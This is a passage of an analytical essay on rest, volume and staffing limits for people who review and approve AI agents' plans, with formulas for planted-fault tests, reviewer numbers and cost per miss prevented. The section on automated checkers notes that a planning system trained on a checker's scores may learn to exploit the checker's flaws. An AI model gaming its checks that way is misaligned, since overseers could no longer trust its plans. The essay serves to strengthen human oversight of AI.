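Suppose 1,000 plans include 20 faulty ones. Reviewers as accurate as the radiologists in Hanna and colleagues' experiment would catch about 14 of them near the end of a day shift and 12 after a night shift. Reviewers as accurate as Anthropic's testers would catch about 3 early in a session and 1 after 50 requests. Both groups lose about 2 catches, so the decline matters even when reviewers catch few faulty plans to begin with. However, the testers' decline may come from habit rather than fatigue, in which case rest would not fix it.

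The formula also caps the benefit of a limit, which cannot stop more faulty plans than a rested reviewer would catch. An employer whose rested reviewers find 3 faults in 20 should improve the review before changing the roster, for example by giving reviewers more information about each plan or fewer plans to read.

Others might accept that reviewers get worse but attribute it to volume rather than hours. In Turan's simulation, the share of dangerous actions that got through under the best policy fell from 42% to 22% when the reviewer could handle 50 actions before tiring instead of 25. That improvement was bigger than the one from choosing the best share of actions to send for review. Turan assumed how the reviewer tires, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But the ROSTERS trial of medical residents also suggests that a heavy workload can cancel the benefit of rest.

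This is a strong argument for a volume cap, but it does not remove the need for limits on hours. A reviewer who has read only three plans by 4 a.m. may still have been awake for eighteen hours. Quiet nights also carry a risk. Controllers in NASA's study had more lapses when they rated their workload lower.

### Second reviewers

An employer could have a second person check every plan to compensate for reviewers' fatigue. How much this helps depends on whether the two people miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 40% of faulty plans, the same share of fractures that the radiologists missed after a night shift. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 16% of faulty plans (0.4 × 0.4).

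Some faults are harder to see than others, though. Suppose half of them are subtle and each reviewer misses 70% of those, while the other half are plain and each misses 10%. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but a fault now gets past both 25% of the time:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25

Even so, two tired reviewers would miss less than one radiologist near the end of a day shift, who missed 31%. For the few plans that could do great harm, a second reviewer may be a better safeguard than a rest rule. For all other plans, a second reviewer adds a lot of work because it doubles the reading. It also helps less if neither reviewer knows about the locked breaker.

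The objection gives little reason to think employers will solve the problem on their own, since an employer unwilling to pay for breaks is unlikely to choose to pay for a second reviewer. Employers pay their reviewers every month but may see a serious miss only once in several years, and customers bear much of the damage from a blackout. Employers also rarely find out how many faults their reviewers miss.

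Reviewers might also adapt without rules, as people learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Following a plan as it runs takes much more attention than judging search results. Experience may well teach reviewers where faults tend to be, but it will not reduce their need for sleep.

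### Automated checkers

Software does not get tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. If an automated checker is better than a person at every hour of the day, it may be best to stop using human review rather than limit reviewers' hours. This argument is convincing for routine commands.

It is weaker for plans that depend on facts the software does not have. The employer could supply some of these facts by connecting the AI system to the shift log, and the system would then probably catch the locked breaker itself. But other facts never reach a log, such as a crew leader's remark that a repair looked temporary.

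Reid and colleagues warn that an AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, or agree with it too readily. If developers then train the planning system on the checker's scores, the system may learn to produce plans that exploit the checker's flaws. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not help much with either problem.

If better checkers settled 90% of plans, however, an employer would need far fewer reviewers and could afford to give them generous rest. The remaining plans would probably be the hardest, so a cap based on ten minutes for an average plan would let each reviewer take on too many.

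### Three kinds of plan review

Live supervision means watching an approved plan as it runs and stopping it if something goes wrong. Air traffic control is the closest existing job, because the work continues even when the controller's attention lapses. The limits for controllers are a sensible starting point, and the proposed drone rule covers almost the same task.

In queued review, the reviewer reads plans from a list one at a time. This resembles reading mammograms or microscope slides, or airport screening from a separate room. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, reports that checkpoint screeners can move to another position after 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, but that this rotation is harder to organise for remote staff, so there is interest in longer stints. Plan reviewers who work remotely could have the same problem, because they may have no other duties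 to rotate to.

An on-call plan reviewer has to wake up, read a plan and decide whether to approve it. The British on-call rule for controllers comes closest to covering this, but it assumes that the controller travels to work, which gives sleep inertia time to fade. A plan reviewer may need a required delay between waking and deciding, like the one for pilots who nap in the cockpit.

If one person does all three jobs in a week, the employer needs to add up the hours across them and ask about work elsewhere. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says controllers' contracts should require them to declare any second job they do during rest periods. Declaring second jobs matters even more for plan reviewers, who could finish a night shift for one company and start work for another without leaving their desk.

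### A first draft of the limits

The draft below gives a number for each kind of review. "Borrowed" means the number is from an existing rule or recommendation for similar work. "Inferred" means evidence or a related rule supports the general idea, but not necessarily the exact figure. "Guess" means a regulator would need to test the number before relying on it.

| | Live supervision | Queued review | On-call approval |
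|---|---|---|---|
| Duty period | 10 hours, or 8 at night (borrowed) | 10 hours, or 8 at night (borrowed) | 20 hours on call, with time spent on approvals counted double (inferred) |
| Time on task | 2 hours, then 30 minutes off (borrowed); 1.5 hours at night (inferred) | 2 hours, then 30 minutes off (inferred) | 1 hour per call (guess) |
| Minimum rest | 12 hours, or 54 after one or two nights (borrowed) | 12 hours, or 54 after one or two nights (borrowed) | 12 hours after a call (inferred); no duty before midday after a quiet night (borrowed) |
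| Night approvals | Two people for irreversible steps from 2 to 6 a.m. (inferred) | Leave anything that can wait for the day shift (inferred) | 30 minutes awake before approving, or a second person if it is urgent (borrowed) |
| Volume cap | 2 running plans at once (guess) | 6 plans per hour of reading (guess) | 3 plans a night (guess) |
| Handover | 15 minutes at a shift change, with the main points repeated back (inferred) | 15 minutes at a shift change, with no plan left half-read (inferred) | 10 minutes to read the shift log (guess) |

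Most of the borrowed numbers are the British limits for controllers. Among the duty-period limits, the exception is the 8-hour night, which comes from the EU's Working Time Directive and is shorter than the British limit of 9.5 hours. Radiologists in Patel and colleagues' study made more errors in the second half of the night, which gives some support to the shorter limit.

The 1.5-hour stint extends the British rule for very early starts to night duties, when fatigue is likely to be at least as severe. For daytime review of queued plans, evidence from mammogram reading suggests that rested reviewers could choose their own breaks instead, as long as they took the same total time off.

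The volume caps are all guesses. Six plans an hour allows ten minutes each, which may be more than enough for a routine software update and far too short for a fourteen-step change to a grid. A better cap would weight plans by their length and risk. It should also be lower for reviewers who work fewer hours, as the limit on microscope slides is.

British rules exclude up to 15 minutes of handover from a controller's duty period. The draft uses the same length but would count it as work, because a reviewer who repeats back the risks in a shift log is already doing part of the job. For live supervision, the main side effect of breaks is more handovers. If two people alternate at one screen every two hours, there are 12 handovers a day, compared with three if each person works a full 8-hour shift. Live supervisors should therefore time their breaks to avoid critical steps in a plan. Queued review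 largely avoids this problem because a reviewer can finish one plan before stopping.

The draft also needs a cumulative cap. British controllers may work no more than 200 hours of ordinary duty in 30 days, or 300 including time on call. They may be on call no more than twice in six days, and normally attend work only once in each on-call period. These limits could apply to reviewers unchanged, but a reviewer at home could easily answer five short calls in a night, and the number of times they are woken may matter more than the hours.

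### Planted test errors

An employer can check whether its limits work by planting faults in the queue and recording how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known-bad outputs or replaying near misses. They would compare the faults reviewers catch under their normal workload with those people find with enough time and resources.

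To test a limit, the employer has to spread the planted faults evenly over the times it wants to compare, such as 10 a.m. and 4 a.m., or the first and last two hours of a shift. The faults also need to resemble real ones. If every planted fault is a wrong number, reviewers will learn to look for wrong numbers. Some faults should be visible only to someone who has read the shift log. The software must block a plan with a planted fault from running even if the reviewer approves it, then tell the reviewer what they missed.

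Screeners can sometimes tell which images are planted. CASRA lists a 2025 study of visual artefacts in the images used at airports, and another on whether the results reliably measure a screener's performance. A reviewer who can recognise a planted plan by its style will score well without getting better at finding real faults.

The test also needs to be large. Suppose the true catch rate is 69% by day and 60% at night, the same gap as in the radiology experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need about 440 planted faults in each period:

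faults per period = 7.84 × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.69 − 0.60)² ≈ 440

If one plan in every 100 were planted, collecting 880 results would take about three months for a team that reads 1,000 plans a day, and years for a team that reads 40 a night.

Such a test measures a roster much better than it measures a person. If 41 reviewers shared the 880 faults, each would see about 21. Someone who catches 65% of faults on average would usually catch between 9 and 17 out of 20, depending on luck. An employer should not discipline or reward anyone based on so few faults.

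The share of planted faults also matters because of the prevalence effect described earlier, which Buser and colleagues found in their screeners too. If 10% of test plans were faulty but only 1% of real ones were, reviewers would probably do better in the test than in real work. The employer can reduce this problem by planting few faults and by using a measure that changes little with the frequency of faults.

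The d′ measure described earlier is not ideal for this. Buser and colleagues found another measure, called d-sub-a, more valid for baggage screening. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, examined it in experiments that included one with 31 security officers. With the recommended slope of 0.6, it is

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + 0.6²)) × (z(H) − 0.6 × z(F))

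where H, F and z have the same meanings as in d′. A slope below 1 allows for faulty items varying more than sound ones. In the earlier example of a reviewer who grew more reluctant to object during the morning, d′ did not change. By dₐ, the reviewer's ability fell from 1.95 to 1.80, so they had also become slightly worse at telling faulty plans from sound ones.

### How many reviewers the limits would require

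The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives a formula for the smallest number of controllers a unit needs:

C = N × D ÷ (365 − R)

C is the number of people employed, rounded up. N is the number who must attend each day, including those who cover breaks. D is the number of days a year the unit is open, and R is the number of days a year each person is unavailable. The authority's examples use an R of 120, made up of 90 rest days, 21 days of leave and 9 public holidays. In one example, an airport unit with two positions open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. needs six people a day and therefore nine on the payroll.

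Suppose an AI system sends 1,000 plans a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and each takes ten minutes to review.

1. The reading takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, a day. Divided by 24, that is 6.9, so seven people must be reading at any time.
2. With 2 hours on and 30 minutes off, each person reads for 80% of a shift. Seven divided by 0.8 is 8.75, so each 8-hour shift needs nine people.
3. Three shifts a day make 27 attendances.
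4. The formula gives 27 × 365 ÷ 245 = 40.2, so the employer needs 41 reviewers.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | People on each 8-hour shift | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 41 |
| No breaks | 7 | 32 |
| 20 minutes on and 10 off, as in airport screening | 11 | 50 |
| 20 days a year per person for sickness and training | 9 | 44 |
| Eight people reading at any time instead of seven | 10 | 45 |
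| Two reviewers for every plan | 18 | 81 |
| 5 minutes per plan | 5 | 23 |
| Software approves half the plans | 5 | 23 |
| Four-fifths of night plans wait until morning | 17 in the morning, 9 in the afternoon, 3 at night | 44 |

The 30-minute breaks account for nine of the 41 reviewers. Allowing for sickness and training adds three more, which an employer should include. The training days could include practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills needed to judge the rest.

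Leaving most night plans until morning also adds three reviewers to the basic 41, because of rounding, but it cuts the night shift from nine people to three. The morning shift would start with a queue of about 267 plans and could clear it by mid-afternoon. Few other changes would remove so much night work with so few extra reviewers, provided that four-fifths of the plans can wait.

Shorter shifts don't necessarily require more staff. In the basic example, each person works 245 shifts of 8 hours, or 1,960 hours a year. If they worked 12-hour shifts for the same yearly total, the employer would still need 41 people. A cap on daily hours raises the number of staff only if people also work fewer hours over the year, or if the shorter shifts don't divide the day evenly.

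The rest required after night duties is a tighter constraint. With nine people on each night shift, 41 reviewers would each work about 80 nights a year. If they worked two nights in a row, they would need 54 hours off after each pair, which takes up two days. Forty such breaks would use 80 of each reviewer's 90 rest days, leaving little flexibility. Moving plans to the morning would ease this constraint too.

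The least realistic assumption is that plans arrive at an even rate. Seven people can read 42 plans an hour, and 41.7 arrive, so they have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. If plans arrive at random and some take much longer to read than others, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of almost three hours. With eight people, the average wait falls to about six minutes. Staffing the eighth position raises the total from 41 reviewers to 45. An employer that staffs only for the average load will therefore have a long queue, which tempts reviewers to hurry.

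A small organisation with one live-supervision screen staffed around the clock needs two people on each of three daily shifts if one must cover the other's breaks. That takes nine employees, compared with five if nobody takes a break. If one person does most of the screen work, the employer could give the other additional duties, but two people who share the screen equally would be better rested.

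On-call cover is much cheaper. Since each person can be on call only two days in six, one on-call position needs at least three reviewers, or four to allow for leave. But a reviewer who finishes a call at 5 a.m. could not start work again until 5 p.m. If calls came on one night in three, the employer would lose about 120 day shifts a year, roughly half a full-time reviewer's work.

### The cost of preventing a miss

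Suppose a reviewer costs $100,000 a year to employ. Forty-one reviewers then cost $4.1 million, or about $11 for each of the 365,000 plans they read in a year. The nine who cover the breaks account for $900,000 of this, or about $2.50 a plan. These are not estimates of real pay, but the calculation shows what an employer would need to know:

cost per miss prevented = yearly cost of the limit ÷ (dangerous plans a year × gain in share caught)

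If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the team will see 365 such plans a year. If the breaks raise the share caught by 3 percentage points, they prevent about 11 misses a year, at about $82,000 each. That is less than a regional blackout would cost but more than a mislabelled delivery would. If the breaks have no effect on accuracy, as in some of the screening studies, their only benefit is that reviewers are more comfortable.

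Better AI systems would weaken the case for breaks on this measure. If dangerous plans became ten times rarer, preventing each miss would cost about $820,000. A single miss on a power grid could still do enough harm to justify that cost, but one in most offices probably would not. The employer should repeat the calculation as the system improves, using the number of real faults and the results from planted ones.

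By the same method, some limits are better value than others. A 30-minute wait before an on-call reviewer approves a non-urgent plan takes half an hour of one person's time. A ban on approving non-urgent plans at night requires three extra reviewers in the staffing example, at about $300,000 a year. Both are cheaper than the breaks, and the evidence is stronger for the causes of fatigue they address, so an employer with a limited budget should probably introduce them first.

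### Pressure for waivers and faster reviews

The staffing table also shows that an employer would save most by shortening reviews. Cutting the review time from ten minutes to five would save 18 reviewers, or $1.8 million a year at the assumed cost, while abolishing the breaks would save nine. The faster reviews would break no rule on duty, rest or breaks, and the roster would differ only in having fewer names. A limit on hours alone would therefore do little to stop an employer from weakening the review, which is the strongest reason to combine it with a volume cap.

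Competition makes this worse, because a company whose rival reviews plans in five minutes must either accept slower decisions and a larger payroll or speed up too. Each might prefer that both take ten minutes, but neither gains by slowing down alone. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by applying the same cap to every company, although the cap might not cover competitors in other countries.

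Employers and regulators have also been willing to relax limits when they become burdensome. The FAA and the controllers' union suspended a rest rule for 2026 because facilities were short of staff. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025) proposes a trial in which American lorry drivers could pause the 14-hour period within which they must finish driving. The FAA also says in a proposal that federal law overrides state rules on meal and rest breaks for flight crews and attendants, because those rules significantly affect airlines' prices, routes and services.

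Some of these changes may be sensible. A driver who rests during a long wait at a warehouse could be safer than one who hurries to finish within 14 hours. But a reviewer's employer could use the same arguments whenever the queue grew. To waive a limit at an American nuclear plant, someone must assess the worker in person and record the reasons. The same conditions would help to separate a real emergency from a permanent shortage of reviewers.

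European employers will also have longer before the AI Act puts pressure on them. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Most of the rules would take effect in December 2027, and those for AI built into products in August 2028. Until then, a company that hires enough reviewers for careful oversight may be competing with others that have not started hiring them.

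Reid and colleagues propose putting part of the limit on the AI system instead. An organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and monitor signs of overload, such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors caught. If the load exceeded the maximum, it would have to add reviewers, delay new plans or pause its less important AI agents.

Suppose one of the nine people on a shift is ill. The other eight can read about 38 plans an hour while nearly 42 arrive, so the queue would grow by 26 plans over the shift. With a cap on hours alone, the manager might ask them to skip breaks or spend less time on each plan. Under Reid and colleagues' proposal, the software would send about 8% fewer plans until a replacement arrived.
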